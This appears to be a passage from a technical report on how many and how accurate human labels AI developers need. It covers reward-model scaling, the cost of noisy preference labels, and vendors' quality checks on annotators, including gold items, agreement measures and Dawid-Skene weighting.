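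Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a simulated annotator again, this time a 70-billion-parameter reward model. They took 1,000 user prompts from a public chatbot comparison site, had a small language model write 600 answers to each, and split the answers into 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they tried values of n up to 8,192 and found the one at which best-of-n gave the highest true reward on 128 new prompts.

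A curve of the form a + b√(log M) accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels had no errors, and about 95% to 96% when random errors changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model with error-free labels, it accounted for 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. These fits are good evidence that returns diminish very quickly.

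The experiment is weaker evidence for the square root. A curve in plain log M fitted the same data almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better once the labels contained errors. The square-root form did predict significantly better for the two larger reward models with error-free labels. The difference matters to a buyer because under a plain logarithm, doubling the gain would mean squaring M instead of raising it to the fourth power. The experiment can't confirm the factor of 1.4 either, because the fitted curves had a free starting point, a, and so tested the shape of the growth, not the ratio between its ends.

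The larger datasets also covered more prompts. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Some, perhaps most, of the improvement may have come from the variety of prompts. A developer who bought 300,000 comparisons on two prompts would surely get a worse model.

A deeper mismatch between the experiment and the theory is that the theory assumes independent rewards, so labels are informative only about answers that somebody has compared. But a reward model is useful because it can judge answers that nobody has compared, and in the experiment it did so on prompts it had never seen. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for this ability to generalise. That is reasonable for a simple model, but the proof then doesn't explain why the curve fits. The rewards were also not normally distributed. For all four prompts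 that Aouad and colleagues examined, bad answers fell further below the average than they would in a normal distribution.

All of these experiments used small reward models and no human labels. Aouad and colleagues used the reward models to select or reweight answers that an existing model had already written, not to train a language model. They name human preferences and this kind of training as the next things to test.

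### Fifteen million votes

Developers can get many more human judgements if they use votes that people cast for other reasons. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) collected about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, and counted the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on these pairs. Larger sets exist, such as the 26 million pairs behind *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), but AI models helped select those.

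Wang and colleagues measured how well each reward model predicted preferences in 12 test sets, which is different from measuring how good a model's answers are after training against that reward model. On tests with planted flaws, such as a factual error or a well-written answer to the wrong question, prediction error fell as a power law in the number of votes for models of every size. On tests with a correct answer, such as mathematics and programming, only the 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily with more votes. The 7-billion-parameter model improved on some of these tests and got worse on others, and the smallest model did not generalise to any of them.

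More votes did not improve results on tests of subjective preference, where the error soon levelled off and sometimes rose. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models' preferences on style came to differ from those in the tests. Early in training, the models relied heavily on length. They were right 82% of the time when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when voters had preferred the shorter one. With more data, they relied less on length and improved on the cases where voters had preferred the shorter answer. Many people and AI judges like long answers, so a reward model that has stopped favouring length can do worse at predicting their choices.

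This can't be the whole explanation, because correcting for style barely changed the results on one of the subjective test sets, which came from trained annotators working under strict quality control. More votes didn't help on that set either. Wang and colleagues leave the question open, but also suggest that people weigh usefulness, relevance and brevity differently.

The number of labels needed can therefore depend on how the answers are judged. When Wang and colleagues used the 72-billion-parameter reward model to choose among 256 answers, results on one automated test, AlpacaEval, were best after 600,000 pairs, while results on another, Arena-Hard, kept improving up to 10 million. Arena-Hard's AI judge is instructed to value concise answers. AlpacaEval's is not, and AlpacaEval scores closely follow answer length.

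Accuracy also depended on the source of the votes. With 800,000 pairs from each site, a reward model trained on Stack Exchange scored 84.4% on a standard test, compared with 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. Free votes also reduced the need for labels collected specifically for training. Wang and colleagues used 7,000 human comparisons to train two models, an ordinary base model and one already trained on 15 million votes. On one set of mathematics comparisons, the first scored 69.9% and the second 77.2%. When they trained with 800,000 comparisons, the gap was smaller, with scores of 79.4% and 83.0%.

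### Written demonstrations

For a time, developers seemed to need very few demonstrations. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on 1,000 demonstrations, most taken from online forums and 200 written by the researchers. Crowd workers compared the answers of the resulting model, also called LIMA, with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, then the strongest model available, and 65% of the time against an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 demonstrations.

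Zhou and colleagues explained this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that demonstrations only teach it which style and format to use. When they trained a smaller model on up to 16 times as many demonstrations, the quality of its answers, as graded by ChatGPT, stayed flat, but better and more varied demonstrations improved it. The plateau fits Meta's decision to stop collecting demonstrations for Llama 2 at 27,540.

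The effect of a small set of labels depends on how quality is measured. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one model on LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations and another on 1,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The first solved 14.7% of new problems of that kind and the second 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers using the prompt from the LIMA study, it chose the first model's answers 84.4% of the time, because it favoured a chatbot's style even in wrong answers.

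Raghavendra and colleagues at Scale AI found that accuracy in mathematics, programming and multi-step questions rose as a power law in the number of examples, which they varied from 100 to 10,000. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. Scale AI benefits if more examples help, but the accuracy figures come from standard tests with known answers, so the finding is hard to dismiss on those grounds. The power law can only hold over a limited range, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

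A formula with a floor avoids that problem. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses one for the model's error on held-out examples:

L = C·D^(-β) + E

Here D is the effective number of training examples, E is the error that no amount of data removes, and C and β are constants fitted for each subject. The first examples reduce L quickly and later ones reduce it by less and less, which is compatible with both LIMA's success and the later gains. Since the constants differ between subjects, no single number of demonstrations is enough for all of them.

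The dispute over the hypothesis has continued, partly because its terms were vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the hypothesis more precise by measuring the length of the program needed to get a given level of performance from a model. Further training makes that program far shorter, even where the base model could already reach the same performance. On this account, both sides were partly right, because an ability can be present after pretraining and still be hard to bring out.

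The number of demonstrations can also be misleading, because a developer can use each one many times. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes experiments with step-by-step reasoning examples that held the number of training updates fixed while varying the number of different examples. Two models did better on hard mathematics and science questions when they saw fewer examples more often. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found no benefit from repeating comparisons. A developer that doubles its demonstrations and also trains for twice as long could easily credit the new demonstrations with an improvement that came from the extra training.

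### Rubrics and environments

No comparable law exists for rubrics. The nearest evidence comes from *CDRRM* (2026), in which Liu, Yan and colleagues trained one model to write rubrics and had another use them to pick the better of two answers. Average accuracy was 85.6% with 1,000 training examples for the rubric writer and 86.0% with 12,000. However, a large language model wrote the example rubrics, and the experiment did not test whether training a model with these rubrics improves its answers. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) suggests that a small number of expert-written rubrics can be unusually effective in training. But its comparison with model-written rubrics involved different base models and training methods, and the researchers call it "suggestive rather than controlled".

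There is more evidence about the effect of adding reinforcement learning environments. *Agent-World* (2026) reports that the average score on four tests of tool use rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978, and that the gains slowed after 500. *RLVE* (2025) compares training on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments and finds that training on more of them improves performance on environments the model was not trained on. Each of these environments can generate an unlimited number of problems, so a shortage of problems can't explain the difference.

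He et al. have come closest to finding a scaling law. Using models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, they separately varied the number of environments, the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each task. They measured error as the negative logarithm of the success rate, and the fall in its removable part followed a power law in each of these numbers. For a model with 8 billion parameters doing mathematics and programming, the exponents were 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. With these exponents, 32 times as many environments would remove about 76% of the removable error, compared with 59% for the same increase in tasks and 32% for attempts.

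He and colleagues claim only that the order of the exponents is general, not their values. The order held in all 21 combinations of model, training method and subject that they tried. The effects also interact, since adding tasks made almost no difference when there were few environments. They found no comparable law for the reward, which in many environments is the part that experts write.

The effect of adding environments depends greatly on what is new about them. Changing only the content, such as giving a new problem with the same tools, had an exponent of 0.07. Changing the tools or rules had an exponent of 0.28, about the same as adding tasks, in cases where He and colleagues could separate it from other changes. Changing the "world", such as using an unfamiliar software project or website, had an exponent of 0.44. In one test with 64 programming environments, spreading them over eight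 software projects instead of one raised the success rate on unseen projects from 18.0% to 26.1%.

A developer buying from a vendor can't use these exponents alone to decide what to buy, because prices differ too. The software that He and colleagues used generated environments for about $4 each, compared with $0.18 for a task. They calculate that new environments stop being the best use of money once each costs more than about $40, and accept that even a software project with a working grader may cost more than that. A simulated office that a team of lawyers has spent weeks filling with documents certainly costs more than $40.

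## How wrong labels change the number needed

Most of the scaling results so far are based on the number of labels and don't account for how many are wrong. A developer with a fixed budget can often either buy more labels or improve their quality, for example by paying three annotators to judge the same item. The right choice depends on how much information is lost when labels are wrong.

### What a flipped label costs

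Suppose a developer has annotators compare answers in two styles, A and B, to learn which style people prefer. Each choice of A scores +1, each choice of B scores -1, and m is the average score when nobody makes a mistake. If people prefer A 55% of the time, m is 0.55 - 0.45, or 0.10.

Now suppose that random mistakes flip each label with probability ρ, independently of the others. The correct labels still average m and the flipped ones average -m, so the overall average is

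(1 - ρ)m + ρ(-m) = (1 - 2ρ)m

Flips multiply the signal by 1 - 2ρ but hardly change the noise. In a close contest, each score has a variance of about 1 with or without flips, so the average of n scores has a standard error of about 1/√n. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore (1 - 2ρ)m√n, the same as n(1 - 2ρ)² clean labels would give.

With an error rate of 25% (ρ = 0.25), the developer needs four times as many labels as it would if they were all correct. An error rate of 10% raises the number needed by a factor of about 1.6, and one of 40% by a factor of 25. At 50%, the labels are no better than random guesses, so no number of them is enough.

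The rule understates how many extra labels are needed when people strongly prefer one option. If they prefer A 90% of the time, estimating that share at ρ = 0.25 takes about nine times as many labels as it would with error-free labels to reach the same precision, rather than the four times the rule gives.

The model of preference comparisons in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) implies the same shrinkage. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, an answer that should win 82% of the time wins only about 66%, and the fitted reward gap falls from 1.5 to about 0.66.

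If all errors are random, a buyer can estimate what a label is worth from agreement alone. Two annotators with flip rate ρ agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 - ρ)² + ρ². Rearranging gives (1 - 2ρ)² = 2 × agreement - 1, where (1 - 2ρ)² is the worth of a label relative to a clean one. The InstructGPT annotators agreed 72.6% of the time, so by this formula each label was worth about 0.45 of a clean one, and the flip rate was about 16%. But this treats every disagreement as a mistake, and careful annotators can disagree for other reasons.

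Needing four times as many labels also matters less to a developer who already has plenty. Under the square-root-log law, cutting the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 75,000 lowers the ceiling on quality by only about 6%.

### One label or several

Suppose annotators are 75% accurate and make independent mistakes. A majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.844

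The majority vote of three labels is wrong 15.6% of the time, so it is worth (1 - 2 × 0.156)², or about 0.47 clean labels. The same three labels would be worth 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 clean labels if they were spread over three different items. Labelling each item once is therefore clearly better when new items are free.

Items often cost something, though. If making one costs as much as c labels, a singly labelled item costs 1 + c and an item with three labels costs 3 + c. The two are equally good value when

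0.25/(1 + c) = 0.473/(3 + c)

which gives c ≈ 1.25. Once an item costs more than that, three labels per item are the better purchase. The last three columns of this table give the number of clean labels' worth of information that a developer gets for the price of 100 labels.

| Labels per item | Accuracy of the majority | Items are free | Item costs 1.25 labels | Item costs 12 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
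| 1 | 75.0% | 25.0 | 11.1 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 84.4% | 15.8 | 11.1 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 89.6% | 12.6 | 10.1 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 92.9% | 10.5 | 8.9 | 3.9 |

Taking the majority also discards how the vote split. With these annotators, a 3-0 vote is right 96% of the time, but a 2-1 vote is right only 75% of the time, no better than a single label. Keeping the split makes three labels worth 0.52 clean labels instead of 0.47, and lowers the break-even cost of an item to about 0.87 times the cost of a label. A majority can also be less accurate than the best annotator alone. For example, if three annotators are 60%, 75% and 90% accurate, their majority is right 85.5% of the time, which is one reason to weight annotators by accuracy.

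In *Get Another Label?*, the classic analysis of this problem, Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) took 12 datasets with known answers, flipped labels at random to imitate annotators' mistakes, and trained simple classifiers on the results. When annotators were 60% accurate and each item cost as much to acquire as three labels, using the majority of five labels per item beat using single labels on 11 datasets and tied on the other. Training on the split of votes did at least as well as training on the majority label, though its advantage disappeared when annotators were 80% accurate.

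Sheng and colleagues also found cases where repeated labels improved the classifier more than new items did, even though new items were free. Under the formula above, this can't happen. In one case, they had 100 examples of mushrooms whose labels were 60% accurate, and relabelling those examples helped more than adding new ones. The formula assumes that training averages out the errors on different items, but the decision trees in these experiments probably fitted some of the individual errors.

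Accuracy also depends on which items get the extra labels. When Sheng and colleagues chose items on which both the votes and a trained model were uncertain, average accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when they spread the labels evenly. Choosing the items with the most divided votes worked badly in the long run, because most of the labels went to a few items, and items whose first three labels were all wrong showed no disagreement and so never got another.

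For test data, the number of labels needed depends on what the developer wants to measure. Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that someone who only wants to find the better of two classifiers should label as many items as possible, buying one label for each. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) asked in *Forest vs Tree* how to make test results reproducible when people disagree about the right label. The smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten labels per item, though for every dataset 1,000 labels or fewer in total were enough on at least one measure. Measures that depend on the full spread of opinion benefited most from extra labels per item, which makes sense because a single label can't show how divided people are.

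### What this means for expert tasks

In an ordinary preference comparison, the human judgement costs more than the item, because a model can write two answers for almost nothing. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, each judgement took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, the formula favours one label per item. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) reached the same conclusion for cheap items and expensive labels, as long as the workers are accurate enough.

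Expert-written tasks, by contrast, cost more to write than to check. Suppose a lawyer spends four hours writing a task and its answer key, and another lawyer at the same hourly rate needs 20 minutes to judge whether the key is right. Writing the task then costs as much as 12 reviews. If reviewers are 75% accurate, three reviews per task give about 1.6 times as much information per dollar as one, and seven give about twice as much. A developer who buys many such tasks and has each one reviewed once would get more information for the same money by buying fewer tasks and having each one reviewed several times.

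The value of repeated review depends on reviews being quick. A GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours to complete, and a reviewer who has to work through all of it may cost as much as the person who wrote it. In that case, a single review is slightly better value than three. Anything that makes a task faster to check, such as a citation for each claim in the answer key, makes repeated review more worthwhile.

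*Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) argues that one label per item is often the only practical choice in medicine and law, because specialists are scarce and expensive. Its examples are medical images and legal documents that already exist, so nearly all the cost is in labelling them.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Under the flip model, the size of the budget doesn't affect the choice between cheap labels and accurate ones. A label that costs $0.10 and is 75% accurate is worth a quarter of a perfect label that costs $1, so it is better value. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) found that budget did matter when it used these prices for language models on five yes-or-no tasks. Buying only cheap labels was best with budgets of up to $64, and buying only accurate ones was best with more than $1,024. In between, a mixture was sometimes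 best. Errors that don't average out would produce this pattern, since they limit how much a model can learn from cheap labels, however many it has.

In an extreme case, every annotator always picks the longer answer, and the longer answer is better in 75% of pairs. Each annotator is 75% accurate, as before. But they all vote the same way on every pair, so a majority vote is also 75% accurate, whether there are three annotators or 3,000. Agreement is 100%, so these labels would be rated perfect under the formula based on agreement.

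More pairs don't help either. A reward model trained on them learns to reward length, so it gives the worse answer a higher score whenever the shorter one is better. The calculation that four labels are needed to match each clean one doesn't apply here, because these wrong labels don't cancel out.

Less extreme biases also do more damage than random flips. Luo and colleagues simulated comparisons in which the true preference was a known direction in a space of features, and flipped between 10% and 40% of the labels. With random flips, ordinary training missed the true direction by about 22 degrees on average. When the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, it missed by about 34 degrees. Correcting for the overall flip rate barely helped, because that rate doesn't show the direction of the bias. One correction method left the angle almost unchanged, and another reduced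 it by about one degree.

Sheng and colleagues acknowledged that real annotators would have correlated errors, which their simulations left out. Their results, including the break-even cost of 1.25 labels, are therefore best read as showing what repeated labels can do in favourable conditions.

### How many real labels are wrong?

The flip rate of a real preference dataset is hard to measure because nobody has a list of the right answers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated it with Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that are likely to be wrong. Cleanlab flagged 38.97% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of human choices between chatbot answers, and 47.77% of those in SHP, which is based on Reddit votes. It flagged far fewer in UltraFeedback (6.09%), which GPT-4 graded, and in HelpSteer (3.58%) and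 PKU-SafeRLHF (1.44%), which people graded wholly or partly.

Cleanlab flagged 38.97% of the HH-RLHF labels as possible errors. It flags a label when a classifier that did not see the item in training confidently predicts a different one. The threshold for confidence comes from the data. If answers labelled "good" get an average probability of 0.8 of being good, then an answer labelled "bad" needs a probability of about 0.8 or more of being good to be flagged. The classifier may be wrong, especially about unusual answers that an expert has judged correctly, so some flagged labels may be right. If all of them were random flips, a label in the dataset would be worth, on average, only about a twentieth of a clean label.

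The two highest figures, for HH-RLHF and SHP, have a further problem. Those datasets record which of two answers people preferred, but Pan and colleagues had the classifier judge each answer on its own. When an annotator compares two excellent answers, one of them has to lose. A classifier that sees only the losing answer may reasonably predict that it won, and the program then flags a correct label. The other three datasets don't have this problem because each answer has a separate grade. This probably explains much of why their figures are lower. A classifier that could not predict the labels at all would disagree with about half of them, which is close to the rate for SHP.

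Even a perfect classifier could not identify every error from one label per comparison. Luo and colleagues calculated the lowest possible misclassification rate for a classifier that knows the true gap in reward, d, and starts by assuming that a label is equally likely to be correct or flipped. That rate is 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), or about 18% for a gap of 1.5. When two answers are nearly equal in reward, an unexpected choice gives almost no evidence of whether the annotator made a mistake.

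In their simulations, where only clear-cut comparisons had flipped labels, their method caught 95% of the flips, and 91% of its flags were correct. With a real language model and random flips, it caught only about 30%, and at most half of its flags were correct, so deleting every flagged comparison would have removed at least as many good labels as bad ones.

### Training on labels flipped on purpose

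Researchers can avoid the problem of unknown errors by flipping a known share of labels before training. Luo and colleagues did this with 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They then used a reward model to compare the trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained on the original labels.

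With no flips, the win rate was 50.0%, as expected. It fell to 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%. Under the flip model, the dataset with 30% flipped was equivalent to about 3,200 clean comparisons. These win rates alone can't confirm the formula, but training on that many clean comparisons and comparing the results would test it directly.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) instead measured improvement over the starting model, which had only supervised fine-tuning. In one of its settings, DPO's win rate over that model was 85.4% with the original labels, 80.4% with 20% of labels flipped and 69.8% with 40% flipped. Under the flip model, each label at 40% is worth a twenty-fifth of a clean one, yet the win rate's margin above 50% was still more than half of what it was with the original labels. This is consistent with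 the steeply diminishing returns described earlier.

Better training methods can reduce the damage. In the same setting, a variant called Dr. DPO still won 81.6% of the time with 40% of the labels flipped. Luo and colleagues' method gives less weight to comparisons whose labels differ from the model's predictions. Its win rate was 53% to 55% at every flip rate they tried, higher than DPO's with the original labels. But it also scored 52.8% with no flips added, so some of its advantage did not come from countering the flips. An earlier method did equally well while spreading its corrections evenly over flipped and unflipped comparisons.

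All of these experiments flipped labels at random, which is the kind of error that training handles best. Pan and colleagues also flipped labels at random, and reduced the harm by filtering out labels that disagreed with those of similar answers. With 20% of labels flipped in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the filter raised the share of variation that the reward model explained from 64% to 77%. The researchers acknowledge that it may fail when errors resemble a consistent pattern. If every annotator preferred longer answers, the wrong labels would match those of similar answers, and the filter could discard the few correct labels that did not.

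## How annotation vendors check workers and data

Developers can filter out some wrong labels during training, but the filters work badly on errors that form a pattern. Vendors try to stop such errors earlier by checking the people they recruit, how those people work and what they submit. The developer then runs its own checks before accepting a delivery.

Suppose a developer orders 200 contract-review tasks from a vendor, each with a rubric, and also wants people to grade model answers against the rubrics. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, reports that rubrics averaged 29 criteria per task in the first version of APEX, a benchmark that Mercor built with about 100 experts. At that length, the order would contain 5,800 criteria, and grading one answer per task would mean deciding whether the answer meets each of them. Some of the checks below work well on those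 quick decisions but badly on the rubrics.

### Recruitment

Mercor's checks start with a CV. Contrary reports that every candidate then sits a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, which reviews the CV, asks about particular skills and follows up on the answers. Candidates can retake the interview up to three times. Some roles also require a written exercise in which the candidate uses a rubric to judge an AI answer. The people Mercor selects then prove their identity through Persona, a verification company, and go through a background check, which Mercor says covers identity, credentials and criminal history.

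An interview like this tests how well a lawyer talks about contracts, which is a different skill from writing criteria that an automatic judge can apply. A good lawyer may never have needed to write such criteria. Mercor also reuses successful assessments for other compatible roles, which saves experts time but means that someone who passed by mistake can use that result for later projects.

Identity checks also don't show whether the person who opened an account is still the one using it. Outlier's *Community Guidelines*, the rules for Scale AI's labelling platform, forbid annotators to share, buy or sell accounts, but people trade them anyway, as AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes. Vendors therefore check location too. Since 17 July 2026, Mercor has blocked sign-ins through VPNs, which hide where a user is connecting from, with no individual exceptions. The block also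 covers Apple's iCloud Private Relay, which is on by default for many subscribers. The check can therefore block an honest annotator by accident and still admit an impostor who uses an ordinary home connection in the right country.

In *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps*, Outlier annotators told The Guardian that they had to sit repeated, unpaid AI interviews to qualify for certain assignments. Several believed the interviews were used to train AI. Scale has since said that it does not use contributors' personal data to train its customers' models.

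### Qualification tests and instructions

Surge recruits through a subsidiary, Data Annotation, whose applicants must pass qualification tests that mimic the labelling they would do, according to Contrary. The vendor uses the scores to decide who may join a project.

The test has to measure the knowledge that the project needs, which isn't always academic. In 2022 Surge relabelled GoEmotions, a Google dataset of Reddit posts sorted by emotion, and judged 30% of the labels severely wrong. The original annotators, in India, had marked "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" as love. They could presumably have passed an English test, but they missed the sarcasm. Surge sells more expensive labelling, so it had an interest in finding a high error rate, but this label is clearly wrong.

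Next the annotator has to learn the project's instructions. Outlier divides this stage into modules, each with a quality threshold, according to a copy of its *Contributor Facing FAQs* on a help-desk demonstration site. A computer scores the assessments. People who fail can't retake them, and Outlier doesn't tell them which answers fell short, to protect the test. That makes sense for a test that many people will take, but Outlier then removes people who misunderstood the instructions without showing them what they misunderstood, and it may not find out either. If half the candidates fail on the same question, the instruction behind it may be the problem.

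Mercor pays annotators to attend its webinars. It also caps weekly hours, partly so that people get feedback before they do too much work the wrong way. Neither measure helps if the instructions are wrong, because annotators who learn them well will all make the same mistakes. They will also score well on a test written by the team that wrote the instructions.

### Gold items

A gold item is a task with a known answer that the vendor mixes into the ordinary work. Clickworker's 2021 help page *Quality assurance has excluded me from a project. Why?* describes the usual procedure. Staff write test questions in advance and scatter them through the project, and the system automatically excludes anyone who gets too many wrong. Contrary reports that Surge also uses hidden quizzes.

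The vendor has to choose a pass mark. Suppose it wants people who are 90% accurate and asks for 18 correct answers out of 20. Someone who is only 70% accurate passes with probability

190 × 0.7^18 × 0.3² + 20 × 0.7^19 × 0.3 + 0.7^20 = 0.035

The terms are the chances of getting exactly 18, 19 and 20 answers right, and 190 is the number of ways to choose which two are wrong. So only 3.5% of these people pass the test. But the same sum for someone who is 90% accurate is 0.677, so 32% of the people the vendor wants also fail.

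| Pass mark | Admitted, if 70% accurate | Rejected, if 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 3.5% | 32% |
| 17 of 20 | 11% | 13% |
| 16 of 20 | 24% | 4% |
| 80 of 100 | under 2% | under 0.1% |

Raising the pass mark on a 20-item test keeps out more weak annotators but also rejects more good ones. A longer test passes fewer weak annotators and rejects fewer good ones. Retakes also help. If the pass mark is 18 out of 20 and everyone who fails can try three more times on new items, 99% of the good annotators eventually pass, along with 13% of the weak ones. A vendor that used this pass mark and, like Outlier, forbade retakes would permanently turn away a third of its good applicants.

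The quality of the people who pass also depends on who applied. If nine applicants in ten are 70% accurate and one in ten is 90% accurate, about a third of those who score at least 18 out of 20 are from the weaker group. A high-paying project that attracts many weak applicants therefore needs a stricter test than one that recruits from a single hospital.

Gold items can also catch people who pass the entry test and then stop trying, but slowly. If one item in 20 is gold, an annotator grading our contract rubrics will make 380 ordinary decisions before the vendor has 20 gold answers to judge by.

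The method hardly works for the lawyers who write the rubrics. A gold item needs an answer fixed in advance, and Clickworker says it only uses test questions that are "plain and straightforward". Two good lawyers can write quite different rubrics for the same contract. One might have a single criterion for the liability clause and the other four, and a vendor can't mark either of them wrong by comparing it with a stored answer, so somebody has to read the rubric and judge it. The vendor also can't easily hide a test among the real tasks, because the lawyers invent the tasks themselves.

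Testing each lawyer on 20 gold tasks would be too expensive in any case. At four hours per task, the test would take 80 hours and cost $6,800 per lawyer at $85 an hour, Mercor's average rate in October 2025, according to Contrary. If 20 lawyers share the order of 200 tasks, each writes only ten, so the test would take twice as long as the job.

Gold items are more useful for testing the people who review rubrics. A vendor can take a sound rubric, change a notice period from 30 days to 90, and see whether the reviewer notices. This measures how well reviewers find the kinds of error the vendor thought to plant.

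### Agreement between annotators

Most items have no gold answer, so vendors also give some of them to several annotators and compare their labels. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that two people label the same way. It can be misleadingly high when one label is much more common than the other.

Suppose two annotators each label the same 100 answers as safe or unsafe. Each marks 90 of them safe, and they agree on 90. If they had labelled at random, at the same rates, both would have said "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers and both would have said "unsafe" on 1%. They would have agreed 82% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered. With p_o for observed agreement and p_e for agreement expected by chance,

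κ = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e) = (0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Both annotators called the same 85 answers safe and the same 5 unsafe, and each flagged 5 answers that the other had passed. The kappa of 0.44 is a fair description because they agreed on only 5 of the 15 answers that at least one of them flagged. The 90% agreement figure therefore offers little reassurance to a developer buying labels to find unsafe answers.

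If the same two people had labelled a set in which each marked half the answers safe, chance agreement would have been 50%, and 90% raw agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappa is therefore a poor basis for comparing projects, and a contract that requires a kappa of 0.8 is much harder to meet when one label is rare.

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators who have labelled the same items. In a large project, hundreds of annotators each see a different part of the data. Krippendorff's alpha handles this by pooling all the labels:

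α = 1 - D_o/D_e

Here D_o is the average disagreement between labels for the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool. In the safety example D_o is 0.10. The pool contains 180 "safe" labels and 20 "unsafe" ones, so two random labels differ with probability (2 × 180 × 20)/(200 × 199), or 0.181. Alpha is then 1 - 0.10/0.181, or 0.45, almost the same as kappa.

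Alpha also lets the user decide how much a disagreement counts. With categories such as safe and unsafe, every mismatch counts as 1. With ratings from 1 to 10, users commonly square the difference, so 7 against 8 counts as 1 and 2 against 9 counts as 49. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, suggested requiring an alpha of at least 0.8, or at least 0.667 for tentative conclusions, and the safety labels score well below both.

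Neither measure shows whether a label is right. Treating alpha as a measure of quality assumes that each item has one correct answer, so every disagreement includes a mistake, and that annotators make mistakes independently, so people who agree are probably right. Alpha will be low when careful annotators apply an ambiguous criterion, and high when annotators all share a bias.

### Weighing annotators by their accuracy

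When annotators disagree, the vendor still has to deliver one label. A plain majority vote treats everyone equally, which wastes information if the vendor knows that some people are better than others. Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time answers A, and two who are right 60% of the time answer B. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, the relevant chances are

if A is correct: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144

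if B is correct: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The probability of A is 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036), or 0.8, so the vendor should deliver A even though the majority answered B. At least six annotators with 60% accuracy would all have to answer B to outweigh the one with 90% accuracy.

Vendors rarely know these accuracies in advance. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published an algorithm that estimates them from the labels alone. Suppose annotators X, Y and Z grade the same 100 yes-or-no criteria. They all agree on 34. X stands alone against the other two on 18, Y on 24 and Z on 24. In its simplest form, with one accuracy for each annotator and both answers equally likely, the algorithm works like this:

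1. Take the majority answer to each criterion as provisionally correct.
2. Score each annotator against those answers. X matches 82 of them, and Y and Z match 76 each.
3. Use these scores as accuracies and recalculate how likely each answer is, as in the example above. Where X stands alone, the odds in favour of X are (0.82/0.18) × (0.24/0.76)², or 0.45 to 1, which is a probability of 0.31.
4. Score the annotators again, giving partial credit according to those probabilities. X falls to 78%, and Y and Z fall to 70%.
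5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

The estimated probability that X is right when Y and Z both disagree with it rises with every pass, exceeds one half on the sixth, and settles at 0.8. The estimated accuracies settle at 90% for X and 60% for Y and Z. The algorithm therefore overturns the majority on 18 criteria without using any known correct answers. It relies on how often the three agree with one another. Y and Z each agree with X on 58 criteria but with each other on only 52, which is what we'd expect if X is usually right and the other two are often guessing.

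The full version estimates a separate error rate for each true answer, and how common each answer is. This matters when one label is rare. A worker who marks everything safe is 90% accurate if 90% of the items are safe. But they say "safe" just as often when an item is unsafe, so the full algorithm gives their vote no weight.

All of this assumes that annotators make mistakes independently once the true answer is fixed. Suppose that Y and Z both copy their answers from the same chatbot, which is right 60% of the time. They now agree on everything and always form the majority. X, who is still right 90% of the time, matches them on only 58 criteria. The first pass therefore gives Y and Z an accuracy of 100% and X, the best annotator, the lowest score of 58%. Later passes can't correct this, because Y and Z appear to be always right and X's answers can't outweigh theirs. Hard items cause a milder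 version of the same problem, since annotators are more likely to get them wrong together.

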